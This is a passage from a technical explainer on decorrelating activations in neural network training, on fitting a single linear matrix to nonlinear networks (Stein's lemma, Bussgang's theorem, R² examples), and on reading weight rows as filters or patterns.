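The method in the second row combines COPI's rule for R with plain gradient descent for W. It is as fast as COPI, so the speed comes from the decorrelation. COPI's rule for W adds at most about one percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10. A network can therefore be trained to have decorrelated activations by keeping ordinary backpropagation and adding only the rule for R, as later work did.

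These results come from small networks of a type poorly suited to photographs. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the whole image, reach about 90 per cent on CIFAR-10 in Offergeld and Ahmad's later experiments. The table also counts epochs rather than hours, which favours methods that do more computation per epoch.

COPI did worse than Adam in networks of only one or two layers. Ahmad and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of decorrelating the pixels themselves. The same difficulty matters for the linear approximation matrix, because the shortcut from the pixels to a deeper layer relies on the pixels being decorrelated.

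### Decomposing a measured matrix instead

The older approach measures the second-moment matrix and computes a whitening matrix directly from it. The best-known version is zero-phase component analysis, or ZCA, which subtracts the means, decomposes the covariance matrix as UΛUᵀ, and multiplies the data by UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ. The final multiplication by U turns the whitened data back towards the original axes, so a whitened image still looks like an image. In the two-input example, the ZCA matrix is [[1.12, −0.30], [−0.30, 1.12]]. COPI's rule converges to the same matrix, apart from an overall scale. Ahmad and colleagues found that MNIST digits processed by a trained network's first R look much like ZCA-whitened digits.

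ZCA is exact, but only for the data on which it was computed, and in a network those data change with every weight update. Dalm and colleagues point out that applying it properly would mean decomposing the inputs to every layer, over the whole dataset, at each step of training. Two methods from the 2010s reduce this work in different ways:

- Natural neural networks, which Desjardins and colleagues introduced in 2015, repeat the decomposition only at intervals. Each time, they also invert the new whitening matrix and adjust the layer's weights so that the network's output stays the same. Between updates, the whitening gradually goes out of date.
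- Decorrelated batch normalisation, from Huang and colleagues (2018), whitens each small batch using that batch's own statistics. It has worked in networks with as many as 101 layers.

Batch statistics create two difficulties for the linear approximation. The transformation changes from batch to batch during training, so there is no single R to map a fitted matrix back to the original inputs. A small batch also contains too little information, since the second-moment matrix of 50 images has rank at most 50, far too low to determine a whitening matrix for 784 pixels. COPI's rule can still use such a batch because it needs only the average products and adjusts R slightly each time. After training, R is a fixed part of the network.

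Offergeld and Ahmad trace similar rules for learning the matrix gradually back to work by Silva and Almeida in 1991.

### Why does decorrelation speed up training?

Ordinary gradient descent looks for the steepest way down while limiting the squared size of the change in the weights. In 1998, Shun-ichi Amari proposed the natural gradient, which measures a step by its effect on the model instead. Offergeld and Ahmad explain it as limiting how much the loss changes on individual samples. For one layer, the natural-gradient update is

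ΔW = −η ⟨ggᵀ⟩⁻¹ ⟨gxᵀ⟩ ⟨xxᵀ⟩⁻¹

where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the activation a. The middle factor is the ordinary gradient. The factor on the right is Σ⁻¹, the same inverse that appears in the least-squares formula.

The two-input example shows the effect of that factor. Suppose a single linear unit learns the function 2x₁, starting with both weights at zero. With a squared-error loss, the first gradient step is in the direction [2, 1], the same numbers that the shortcut wrongly gave for these inputs. This step gives x₂ a nonzero weight only because x₂ is correlated with x₁, and later steps have to remove that weight. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ changes the direction to [2, 0], which points directly from the starting weights to the correct ones.

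When the inputs are whitened, Σ⁻¹ is the identity matrix, so ordinary gradient descent already includes this part of the natural gradient. When the inputs are only decorrelated, Σ⁻¹ still rescales each input's weights. Offergeld and Ahmad consider this a minor problem because optimisers such as Adam already adjust step sizes. They also warn that scaling a rarely active input to variance one can produce extremely large values.

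The argument is only approximate for deep networks. It treats each layer as if the others were fixed, and it assumes that g is statistically independent of x, although g depends on the network's output and therefore on x. Decorrelation also does not address the left-hand factor, ⟨ggᵀ⟩⁻¹.

### Deep convolutional networks

Dalm and colleagues took the rule for R to much larger networks in 2024, under the name decorrelated backpropagation. They dropped COPI's target states and trained W by backpropagation with Adam. They also added a setting κ that lets the same rule whiten the inputs. With D for the diagonal part of the second-moment matrix, their rule is

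R ← R − η((1 − κ)E + κ(D − I))R

With κ = 0 this is COPI's rule. With κ = 0.5 it also pushes every variance towards one.

The main test used ResNet-18, the 18-layer image network mentioned earlier, trained on ImageNet with an R for small image patches. Test accuracy peaked at 54.1 per cent with ordinary backpropagation, 54.8 per cent with decorrelation and 55.2 per cent with whitening. The whitened network matched the best accuracy of ordinary training after 1.5 hours instead of 3.7.

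Dalm and colleagues used no data augmentation (random changes to the training images), and all of the networks overfitted badly. They ended with more than 99 per cent accuracy on the training images, but test accuracy peaked after 12 epochs with ordinary training and 7 with decorrelation. The time saved is therefore from the early part of training, and might be different in the longer runs with augmentation that people usually use for such networks.

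Dalm and colleagues repeated the comparison on AlexNet, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. Decorrelation helped in all three, but the advantage was smaller in larger networks, especially when measured in hours of training. They could only partly explain this by the greater overhead in larger networks. They also found that the method needs careful tuning, because its stability depends on the ratio between the learning rates for W and R.

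### Changing R changes the network

The rule itself may cause part of this instability. Suppose a unit has weights W = [1, 0] and R is the identity, so the unit computes y₁. The hand-worked update above changes R to [[1, −0.05], [−0.05, 1]]. The unit now computes y₁ − 0.05y₂, although the task did not require this change.

Offergeld and Ahmad make this a central point in a 2026 revision of their July 2024 paper. They show that, in a simple linear network, updating R can raise or lower the loss by an amount that the decorrelation rule does not control. A small learning rate for R limits the damage but also slows decorrelation. They expect the problem to be worse in very deep networks and with momentum optimisers, which reuse earlier gradients that no longer fit the changed network.

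The remedy is to change W at the same time, so that the product WR stays the same:

W_new = W R (R_new)⁻¹

In the example, the corrected weights are about [1.0025, 0.0501], so the unit computes y₁ again. Natural neural networks made the same kind of correction, but by explicitly inverting a matrix. Offergeld and Ahmad derive a formula that needs no inversion when R changes after every sample. With batches, which nearly everyone uses, the exact correction requires at least one matrix inversion.

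The network can keep its original correlated inputs and still benefit from R if training uses the gradient correction by RᵀR mentioned earlier. This version trains equally well in theory, but computing the linear approximation then requires RᵀR in place of Σ⁻¹ in the least-squares formula.

In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with error signals from backpropagation, the revised method matched or beat Shampoo and Muon, two optimisers that transform the gradient with matrix operations. Muon did better than the revised method with feedback alignment. The revised method took about a quarter less time per epoch than Shampoo but three times as long as Muon. For most people, Muon is therefore a way to speed up training that takes less computing time per epoch, but it leaves the activations correlated.

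The rule for R is also useful where backpropagation is impractical. In *Noise-based Local Learning using Stochastic Magnetic Tunnel Junctions*, Koenders, Schnitzpan and colleagues (2024) trained simulated networks with noise recorded from a magnetic device, perturbing the units and measuring whether the loss rose or fell. In networks with several layers, this method lags well behind gradient descent unless the inputs to each layer are decorrelated.

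### Transformers

*Decorrelation Speeds Up Vision Transformers* (Carrigg, van Gastel and colleagues, October 2025) reported the first large test on a transformer. The network divides an image into patches and represents each one by 768 numbers. An encoder of 12 blocks processes the visible patches, and a small decoder learns to reconstruct the 75 per cent that are hidden. Carrigg and colleagues placed an R before the attention layers and feedforward layers of every encoder block, and another before the layer that first turns patches into vectors.

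Each epoch took 37.3 per cent longer, but the decorrelated network reached the ordinary network's best validation loss 4.6 hours (21.1 per cent) sooner. After further training to label the regions of an image, it scored 0.196 on the standard measure of overlap with the correct regions, compared with 0.185 for the ordinary network. Carrigg and colleagues used only a tenth of each dataset, to imitate companies with little data, so how much time the method would save on full datasets is unknown.

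Applying the same rule to the decoder made training unstable, and some runs failed to converge. Carrigg and colleagues suspect that the decoder's inputs have few correlations to remove. Longer training runs could also become unstable near the end. They blame the schedule, which reduces the learning rate for W almost to zero but leaves the rate for R constant. This would fit Offergeld and Ahmad's argument, because R then keeps changing the network's function while W can no longer compensate. Nobody seems to have tested whether correcting W would solve either problem.

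Recent work on language models puts the whitening in the optimiser. *A Stable Whitening Optimizer for Efficient Neural Network Training* (Frans, Levine and Abbeel, 2025) presents SPlus, a method that builds on Shampoo. On a set of transformer tasks that included language modelling, SPlus matched Adam's validation performance in 44 per cent of the steps and 62 per cent of the training time. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) describes a method for pretraining language models that computes each weight update as if the layer's inputs were whitened. Both methods leave the activations correlated, so the diagonal shortcut does not apply to the resulting models.

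### How complete is the decorrelation?

Dalm and colleagues tracked the average squared product between different inputs at every layer of ResNet-18. This average fell rapidly during the first ten epochs and stayed low until the end of training. This is good evidence that the rule works throughout a deep network, but it doesn't establish that the shortcut would be accurate there. An average can hide a few large correlations, especially for inputs with small variances, and this one also excludes pairs from different patches. Ahmad and colleagues, who used the shortcut, do not report how much correlation remained in their trained networks.

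The rule is likely to leave correlations between inputs that vary little. Once the average products are small, each update reduces the average product of inputs i and j by a fraction of about η(⟨xᵢ²⟩ + ⟨xⱼ²⟩). With Ahmad and colleagues' learning rate η of 0.0001 and 1,200 batches per epoch on MNIST, this product halves in about three epochs for two inputs of variance 1, but takes about 290 epochs to halve for two inputs of variance 0.01. Neighbouring pixels that are black in most images could therefore stay strongly correlated throughout training, which may be part of why the pixels were hard to decorrelate. A single opening epoch is too short to decorrelate them.

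Random variation between batches also keeps R changing slightly. Larger samples reduce this noise but need more memory. Carrigg and colleagues found that estimating the correlations from 5 per cent of each batch could make training unstable, that 10 and 20 per cent worked equally well, and that 50 per cent needed more memory than their hardware had.

Carrigg and colleagues' transformer would suit the shortcut better than a convolutional network in one respect. Each feedforward block processes each patch's vector separately, and R decorrelates the numbers within that vector, which are the inputs used to fit one matrix to the block. However, they store only the product WR after training, so R would have to be saved as well. The benefit would be small anyway, as it was for the 784 pixels of MNIST.

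## When does a single matrix describe a nonlinear network well?

Decorrelating the inputs makes B easier to compute but not more accurate, since the best fit is the same function either way. The fit's R² depends on the function the network computes and on the data. Even with perfectly whitened inputs, a network can compute a function that no matrix approximates well.

### Examples with one and two inputs

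Let x be a standard normal variable. The least-squares line for predicting f(x) from x, fitted with an intercept, has slope E[x f(x)], and its R² is the square of that slope divided by the variance of f(x).

| Function | Best slope | Output variance | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| Cube | 3 | 15 | 0.6 |
| Absolute value | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |

The ReLU is easiest to understand as a sum of two parts:

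max(0, x) = x/2 + |x|/2

A ReLU can be written as x/2 + |x|/2. The first term is linear. The second has the same value at x and −x, so if the distribution of x is symmetric about zero, its product with x averages to zero and it adds nothing to the slope. The least-squares line therefore fits the first term exactly and predicts only the mean of the second. The slope is 0.5 for every such distribution, but R² varies, and is 0.8 for a uniform distribution.

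For standard normal inputs, the least-squares line for x³ has a slope of 3, even though the tangent at zero is flat. This is because least squares weights large errors heavily, and the cube is steep where its values are large. The best line for |x| is a constant of about 0.8, although x fully determines the output. An R² of zero therefore rules out a linear relationship, but the output may still depend on the input in a nonlinear way.

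With two independent standard normal inputs, a linear fit also misses the product x₁x₂ completely, because E[x₁x₂ · x₁] = E[x₁²]E[x₂] = 0, and the same holds for x₂. These inputs are already white, so decorrelation can't improve the fit. If both inputs instead have mean 1, they can be written as 1 + u and 1 + v, where u and v are independent standard normals. Their product is 1 + u + v + uv, and the linear fit captures every term except uv, giving an R² of 2/3.

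A network's R² can also be very different from that of its units. For example, the ReLU units max(0, x) and max(0, −x) each have an R² of 0.73, but their difference is x, which has an R² of 1, and their sum is |x|, which has an R² of 0.

### Stein's lemma and the average Jacobian

The proof of Stein's lemma, which makes B the average Jacobian for Gaussian inputs, needs only one integration by parts. The standard normal density p(x) is proportional to exp(−x²/2), so its derivative is p′(x) = −x p(x). Therefore

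E[x f(x)] = ∫ f(x) x p(x) dx = −∫ f(x) p′(x) dx = ∫ f′(x) p(x) dx = E[f′(x)]

The third step is integration by parts. The boundary term vanishes as long as f grows more slowly than the density decays. The left side is the best slope and the right side is the average derivative, which gives the slopes in the table. The ReLU has slope 0 on half of the inputs and 1 on the other half, so its average is 1/2. The derivative of the cube is 3x², which averages 3. The absolute value has slopes of −1 and 1, which average to 0.

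For several inputs with mean zero and covariance Σ, the gradient of the density is −Σ⁻¹x p(x), and the same steps give

B = E[f(x)xᵀ]Σ⁻¹ = E[J(x)]

where J(x) is the Jacobian at x. If the means are not zero, subtracting them first gives the same result.

A single matrix describes a network well if the network's Jacobian J(x) stays close to its average, B, across inputs. For whitened Gaussian inputs, the mean squared residual is at most half the average squared Frobenius distance between J(x) and B. This follows from applying the Gaussian Poincaré inequality after removing the linear part of the function. For the ReLU, the Jacobian is always 0.5 away from B, so the bound is 0.125, and the actual mean squared residual is 0.09. For x₁x₂, the bound and the mean squared residual are both 1.

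B can predict a network's outputs very well even when it is a poor guide to how they respond to very small changes in the input. For example, the function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) has slopes between −9 and 11, but the line x predicts it with an R² of about 0.99995.

### What fails for other distributions

For a single input, the best slope is always a weighted average of derivatives. The weights, which Shlomo Yitzhaki derived in 1996, are the starting point of Kunievsky (2025), in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*. The weight at a point t is

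w(t) = E[x − μ | x > t] · P(x > t) / Var(x)

where μ is the mean of x. The weights are largest at the mean and fall to zero at the ends of the range. For a Gaussian, they equal the density, which gives Stein's lemma again. For a uniform distribution between −1 and 1, they are ¾(1 − t²), while the density is ½ throughout. The derivative of the cube then has a plain average of 1, but the best slope is only 0.6, because the steep ends of the curve get little weight.

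Kunievsky proves that, with several inputs, the coefficient of an input is a weighted average of the output's derivatives with respect to that input if the input's mean, given the other inputs, is a linear function of them. Gaussian inputs and independent inputs both meet this condition. Otherwise, the weights add up to less than one, and the coefficient includes a bias term that depends on how the output varies with the nonlinear part of the relationship between the inputs.

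Decorrelated inputs can fail this condition. Let x₁ be standard normal and let x₂ = x₁² − 1. Both have mean zero, and their average product is E[x₁³] − E[x₁] = 0, so they are decorrelated. Suppose a network computes x₁² and ignores x₂. Since x₁² = x₂ + 1, the least-squares fit gives x₂ a coefficient of 1 and x₁ a coefficient of 0. The fit is perfect on these data, but its coefficients wrongly suggest that the network uses x₂ and ignores x₁. The network's average Jacobian is zero for both inputs.

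COPI removes correlations but not this kind of dependence. Its decorrelated inputs make the shortcut formula valid, but they don't guarantee that each coefficient measures the effect of its own input.

### Bussgang's theorem and the best linear approximation

Electrical engineers have used the same approximation since the 1950s, to analyse amplifiers and other components that distort a signal. In a 1952 report at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Julian Bussgang considered two Gaussian signals, x and s, one of which passes through a nonlinear device f. Bussgang's theorem states that the distortion changes their average product only by a constant factor:

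E[f(x)s] = B · E[xs], where B = E[f(x)x] / E[x²]

The proof uses the fact that two jointly Gaussian signals x and s with mean zero always satisfy s = cx + e, where c is a constant and e is independent of x. When this is substituted into E[f(x)s], the term with e averages to zero, which leaves E[f(x)s] = c E[f(x)x], with c = E[xs]/E[x²].

The device's output is therefore Bx plus a distortion uncorrelated with both x and s. Demir and Björnson (2020), in *The Bussgang Decomposition of Non-Linear Systems*, point out that Bussgang's report never explicitly states the decomposition now named after him. They also stress that the distortion is not independent of the signal. Treating it as independent noise gives a lower bound on how much data a channel can carry, and a receiver that uses the information in the distortion may do better.

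One of Demir and Björnson's examples is a device that records only the sign of its input. Its output is 1 or −1, so its average derivative comes entirely from the jump between them. For an input with standard deviation σ, the gain B is √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8 when σ is 1. Doubling σ halves the gain, because the output doesn't get any larger, but R² stays at 2/π, about 0.64.

For several signals, the gain becomes the matrix ⟨yxᵀ⟩Σ⁻¹, the same formula as for a network. If a nonlinear function acts on each signal separately and the signals are Gaussian, the matrix is diagonal, even if the signals are correlated. With other distributions, the matrix usually has off-diagonal entries, because one signal can help to predict the distorted version of another. The output is still a linear part plus a residual uncorrelated with the input if the gain is calculated from the actual input distribution, as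 *Bussgang revisited* (2024) notes for a single signal. However, the residual is no longer guaranteed to be uncorrelated with other signals such as s.

Engineers who build models of machines and circuits from measurements call this fit the "best linear approximation". Schoukens and Tiels (2016), in *Identification of Block-Oriented Nonlinear Systems starting from Linear Approximations*, define it only for a given class of input signals, because it depends on the distribution of the signal's values and on the signal's frequency content. They use it as a first step towards a nonlinear model. They also note that Bussgang's theorem extends beyond Gaussian signals, for example to signals with elliptically symmetric distributions, whose contours of equal density are ellipses.

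### Fitting across two layers

It might seem possible to fit one matrix to each layer and multiply the results. This generally gives a different matrix from fitting the two layers together. Let h be the output of the first layer and y the output of the second, and subtract all the means so that the intercepts drop out. The two separate fits are

h = B₁x + r₁, with E[r₁xᵀ] = 0

y = B₂h + r₂, with E[r₂hᵀ] = 0

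Substituting the first into the second gives

y = B₂B₁x + B₂r₁ + r₂

Now multiply both sides by xᵀ and average. The term with r₁ vanishes, which leaves

E[yxᵀ] = B₂B₁Σ + E[r₂xᵀ]

and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives the matrix for both layers together:

B = B₂B₁ + E[r₂xᵀ]Σ⁻¹

The last term is the regression of the second layer's residual, r₂, on the network's input, x. r₂ is uncorrelated with h but can still be correlated with x, because x is not usually a linear function of h.

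Suppose that x is standard normal, the first layer cubes it, and the second takes the cube root. The two layers together return x, so B = 1 and R² = 1. Fitting each layer separately gives B₁ = 3 and B₂ = E[x⁴]/E[x⁶] = 3/15 = 0.2, each with an R² of 0.6, so B₂B₁ = 0.6. The second layer's residual is x − 0.2x³, and its average product with x is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which equals the difference between B and B₂B₁.

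The second layer here undoes the nonlinearity of the first. A network can also have a lower R² than each of its layers, as with the earlier pair of ReLU units. If the second layer adds their outputs, that layer is perfectly linear and the first layer has an R² of 0.73, but the whole network has an R² of zero. The R² values of single layers therefore set neither an upper nor a lower limit on the R² of several layers together.

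The extra term is zero if the second layer is linear, because r₂ is then zero. It is also zero if x and h are jointly Gaussian, by Bussgang's theorem with h as the signal being distorted and x as the other signal. But the output of a ReLU layer can't be Gaussian, since many of its values are exactly zero. Schoukens and Tiels mention that for infinitely small signals, the linearisation of a chain of components also equals the product of their linearisations. This is the chain rule for tangents, and it doesn't apply to fits across a whole dataset.

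Fitting one matrix to both layers at once takes only one regression, and the matrix's error on the data used for the fit is never larger than that of the product B₂B₁.

### Which layers need their nonlinearity?

The later layers of image classifiers seem to need nonlinearity least. In *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10, in an experiment first posted in 2023. One was an ordinary ReLU network, and the other had three ReLU layers followed by five linear layers. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the output of each layer to measure how well that layer separates the ten classes.

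In both networks, the probes' accuracy on the training images rose quickly over the first layers, then stayed nearly perfect. The later layers mainly compressed the data, moving images of the same class closer together and different classes farther apart. The linear layers did this much as the ReLU layers did. The five linear layers can be multiplied into a single 10 × 1,024 matrix, which replaces more than four million numbers with about 10,000.

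Wang and colleagues also added one to seven linear or ReLU layers to a network with two ReLU layers. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, improved with depth for both kinds of added layer. Extra linear layers can't enlarge the set of functions a network can compute, so they must have improved accuracy through their effect on training.

The linear layers in these networks were trained from scratch, together with the layers before them. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a classifier can work without nonlinearity in its later layers, but not that the later layers of an ordinary trained network are close to linear. Testing that would require fitting B to those layers and computing R².

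In *The Tunnel Effect* (2023), Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues also used probes to study ordinary trained networks. They recorded the first layer at which a probe reached 95 per cent of the network's final accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this was layer 4 of 13 in a fully connected network, 7 of 19 in the convolutional network VGG-19, and 20 of 34 in ResNet-34. In fully connected networks of different depths, it was always around the fourth layer, so extra layers only lengthened the stretch after it, which they call the tunnel. Harder tasks need more layers to reach 95 per cent. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, ResNet-34 reached it at layer 29.

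A probe, however, measures something different from R². It learns from the correct labels and only has to pick the right class, whereas B has to reproduce the network's output values. For example, the best linear fit to the sign function, 0.8x, has an R² of only 0.64, but it always has the same sign as the function, so a two-class classifier would make the same decisions with either. Layers that squeeze each class into a tight cluster act somewhat like a sign function, so a matrix could preserve nearly all of a classifier's decisions while predicting its outputs rather badly.

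Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff (2023), in *Nonlinear Advantage*, removed nonlinearity from trained networks. They gave each group of units an adjustable slope for negative inputs, which is 0 in a ReLU and 1 in a linear unit, and added a penalty that pushed these slopes towards 1 as training continued. Making many units linear this way lowered a 56-layer residual network's accuracy from 92.7 to 89.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, and from 69.9 to 68.3 per cent on CIFAR-100.

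They then trained new networks from scratch with the same units linear from the start. On CIFAR-10, these did about as well as the networks linearised after training. On CIFAR-100, a version without residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it) reached only 45.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 54.8 per cent when the same units became linear after training. Some of the nonlinearity in a trained network is therefore useful mostly during training. This is compatible with Belrose and Rigg's finding that the linear fit to a small digit classifier gets worse during training, because a network can be close to linear early in training and still need its nonlinear units to learn the rest of the task.

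*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* found that, in language models, replacing a feedforward block with a matrix usually hurt performance least in the middle of the network. One or two blocks were critical, and their position differed from model to model. The rule that later layers matter least therefore does not carry over to language models.

### A new input distribution means a new matrix

A nonlinear network has no single linear approximation matrix, only one for each distribution of inputs. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, prove that the least-squares coefficients depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the function is nonlinear. *Using the Best Linear Approximation With Varying Excitation Signals* (2018) covers the case of one nonlinear component with Gaussian input, where the best slope is a constant set by the input's mean and variance.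 For a ReLU whose input has variance one, changing only the mean has a large effect:

| Mean of the input | Best slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| −1 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Units that are active on almost every input are nearly linear, while a straight line describes rarely active units poorly.

A matrix that fits one distribution very well can be useless on another. For a ReLU whose inputs have a mean of 1, the best line is 0.84x + 0.24. If the mean shifts to −1, this line predicts large negative outputs, which a ReLU can't produce, and its R² falls from 0.94 to about −13. A negative R² means that the line is less accurate than always predicting the new mean output.

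Buja and colleagues also point out that a linear model looks better over a narrow range of inputs. For example, the cube has an R² of 0.98 when the input is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. But narrowing the range only helps where the function has a slope. The cube is flat at zero, and its R² for a Gaussian centred there stays at 0.6 however narrow the Gaussian is, because the curve keeps the same shape at every scale. A high R² may therefore reflect a dataset with little variety, so B is worth fitting separately on different parts of the data, such as different classes of image. If the matrices differ by more than chance would explain, the network is nonlinear over the combined range.

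Buja and colleagues show that fits to two random samples from the same distribution differ if the function is nonlinear, because each sample covers the curve slightly differently. This happens even though the network contains no noise. For the ReLU with standard normal input, the fitted slope typically varies by about 0.05 with 100 inputs per sample and by 0.005 with 10,000.

R also does not decorrelate new data in general, because their correlations differ from those it was trained to remove. The shortcut's error term BED⁻¹ then returns, so computing a new B requires either updating R first or using the full least-squares formula.

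## What do the rows of the matrix show about a network's units?

A row of B has one coefficient for every input. When the inputs are the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, arranging a row in a 28 by 28 grid turns it into an image. Cells are bright where a brighter pixel raises the output and dark where it lowers it. The output can be a hidden unit's activation instead of a final score, so B can provide an image for any unit in any layer.

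Write x for the raw pixels, z = Rx for the decorrelated pixels and aᵢ for the activation of unit i. The shortcut then gives row i as

Bᵢⱼ = ⟨aᵢzⱼ⟩ / ⟨zⱼ²⟩

Over all pixels, the numerator is an average of the training images weighted by the unit's activation, so images with a negative activation are subtracted. Among all inputs with the same sum of squares, the one proportional to the row gives the highest linear prediction, so researchers often call such a picture the unit's preferred input. But the unit itself may respond more strongly to a very different image.

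### COPI's pictures of hidden units

Ahmad and colleagues drew these pictures for one of their seven-layer MNIST networks. They plotted 100 random units from layers 2, 4 and 6, and the ten units of layer 7. They skipped layer 1 because its activations are exactly Wz, so its rows are its weights and a fit would add nothing.

The pictures look more like digits in deeper layers. Some look like a digit, and others look like a photographic negative of one. Ahmad and colleagues call the selectivity shown by the negatives "anti-digit". An anti-digit unit's activation falls when the digit appears.

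This evidence is thin because it comes from a single network, and Ahmad and colleagues judged the pictures by eye, with no measure of how digit-like they are and no R² for the individual rows. Choosing the units at random does guard against showing only the most attractive ones.

The pictures from layer 7 would also look like digits for almost any accurate network. Training pushes each output towards 1 for its own digit and 0 for the others. If an output's activation matched these targets exactly, ⟨aᵢzⱼ⟩ would be about a tenth of the average of zⱼ over the images of its digit, because about a tenth of the images show that digit. The picture would then be the average decorrelated image of the digit, with each pixel rescaled, and would contain no information about how the network recognises digits. The same applies to a lesser degree to hidden units whose activations follow the labels closely.

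The formula also has no intercept, so unless the pixels have mean zero, a unit with constant activation still gets a picture, which is a rescaled average of all the training images.

### Filters and patterns

COPI's pictures show the coefficients of decorrelated pixels. They still look like images because R acts much like ZCA whitening, subtracting from each pixel a weighted mixture of other pixels, mostly its neighbours. A bright cell therefore means that the activation tends to be higher when that pixel is brighter than expected from its surroundings. Multiplying the row by R gives the coefficients of the raw pixels instead.

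For raw pixels there are two pictures to choose from, and they can look very different. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call them filters and patterns. A filter is the list of coefficients that computes an output from the inputs. A pattern describes how strongly each input varies with that output. For a single output with filter w, written as a row, and inputs with mean zero, the pattern is proportional to

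⟨axᵀ⟩ = wΣ

With several outputs, the formula also multiplies by the inverse of the outputs' covariance matrix.

Haufe and colleagues give an example with two measurement channels. The first records a signal s plus interference d, such as a heartbeat, and the second records only the interference, so x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers s, so the filter is [1, −1]. The two weights have equal magnitude, even though the second channel contains none of the signal.

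If s and d are independent with variance one, then Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and the pattern is [1, −1]Σ = [1, 0]. ZCA whitening gives a third answer:

| Picture | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, w | 1 | −1 |
| Coefficients of the whitened inputs, wΣ^(1/2) | 0.89 | −0.45 |
| Pattern, wΣ | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying the filter by Σ^(1/2) gives the whitened coefficients, and multiplying by Σ^(1/2) again gives the pattern. In this sense the whitened coefficients are halfway between the two, so COPI's pictures are approximately halfway between a filter and a pattern in raw pixels.

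In decorrelated pixels, the filter and the pattern differ only in how each pixel is scaled. The pixels' second-moment matrix is diagonal, so each entry of the pattern is the filter's entry multiplied by that pixel's mean square, ⟨zⱼ²⟩. The two are identical if the pixels are whitened, but can still look different if the pixels are only decorrelated, because dividing by ⟨zⱼ²⟩ makes pixels that hardly vary stand out in the filter.

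Haufe and colleagues were concerned about people reading a large weight as evidence that a brain region is involved in a task, a mistake that could lead a surgeon to cut in the wrong place. In their second example, two groups of measurements differ only in channel 1, but the best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Channel 2's correlation with the group is only 0.04, compared with 0.83 for channel 1. Using both channels raises the correlation to 0.92 because channel 2 helps cancel noise in channel 1.

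Statisticians call an input like channel 2 a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need to use age to correct for that rise.

A network that computes x₁ − x₂ uses the suppressor x₂, and changing x₂ alone changes the output, so the weight on x₂ is not an error. The filter predicts how the output changes when someone changes one pixel and leaves the rest alone, as far as the linear approximation holds. The pattern shows which pixels tend to be bright when the unit is active. The average products ⟨yxᵀ⟩ give this pattern correctly, although they gave the wrong coefficients for correlated inputs.

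### Does whitening make weights easier to interpret?

Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, using images in which they knew which pixels mattered. Each 8-by-8-pixel image contained shapes made of four blocks on a noisy background. Smoothing the background made its pixels correlated, so pixels outside the shape became suppressors. Clark and colleagues trained linear, fully connected and convolutional classifiers and applied 16 methods for scoring each pixel's importance.

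Correlated backgrounds made the scores less accurate. Averaged over all methods and tasks, ZCA and two closely related forms of whitening restored accuracy almost to the level for uncorrelated backgrounds. Whitening by a Cholesky factorisation, which depends on the order of the pixels, helped less. The results varied considerably between scoring methods.

Clark and colleagues then worked out the best linear classifier for a two-input problem with one suppressor. None of the four true whitening methods removed the weight on the suppressor, just as the whitened coefficient in the table, −0.45, is smaller in magnitude than −1 but not zero. A fifth method, which replaces each input with the part of it that the other inputs do not predict, did remove the weight, but Clark and colleagues expect this to fail with more inputs. Whitening therefore does not protect against suppressors in general. The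 shift from filter towards pattern may explain why it still helped on average.

*Improving Clinical Interpretability of Linear Neuroimaging Models Through Feature Whitening*, by Petiton, Grigis and colleagues (2026), applies whitening to brain scans. They trained logistic regression to distinguish people with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia from healthy people, using 280 regional volumes of grey matter and cerebrospinal fluid. They whitened only pairs of measurements known to vary together: the left and right versions of each region, and the grey matter and fluid in the same region. For the left-right pairs, they removed only part of the correlation.

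Whitening made no significant difference to accuracy. For bipolar disorder, the area under the ROC curve was 76.4 per cent without whitening and 76.2 per cent with it, where 50 per cent is guessing and 100 per cent is perfect ranking. With whitening, the largest weights agreed better with the regions that ENIGMA, a large international collaboration, had linked to bipolar disorder. For schizophrenia, some important regions moved up the ranking, but the overall correlation with ENIGMA's results was still not significant.

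Petiton and colleagues converted the weights back to the original measurements before ranking them. With ordinary least squares, whitening would then have made no difference, but their logistic regression penalised large weights, and whitening changes which weights are penalised most. The improvement probably comes from this effect on the penalty, so it would not carry over to an unpenalised matrix such as B. The converted weights are still filters, and would have to be multiplied by Σ to give Haufe and colleagues' patterns.

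### Pictures of neurons from white noise

Neuroscientists have long used essentially the same calculation on real neurons, under the names reverse correlation and white-noise analysis. They show an animal random flickering patterns, record when a neuron fires, and average the patterns that came just before each spike to get the spike-triggered average. If y is the number of spikes after stimulus x, this average equals ⟨yx⟩/⟨y⟩. For white noise with variance one, Σ is the identity matrix, so the spike-triggered average is a row of B divided by the neuron's average response.

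Real neurons are nonlinear, since they cannot fire at a negative rate and their firing rate saturates. In *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*, Chichilnisky (2001) explains why the method can work anyway. Suppose the neuron's average response is N(w · x), where w is a fixed list of weights and N is any function of one number. If the stimuli are equally likely in every direction, each stimulus has an equally likely mirror image on the other side of w. Both have the same value of w · x, so they cause the same average response. Their sum points along w, so adding up all such pairs gives a multiple of w.

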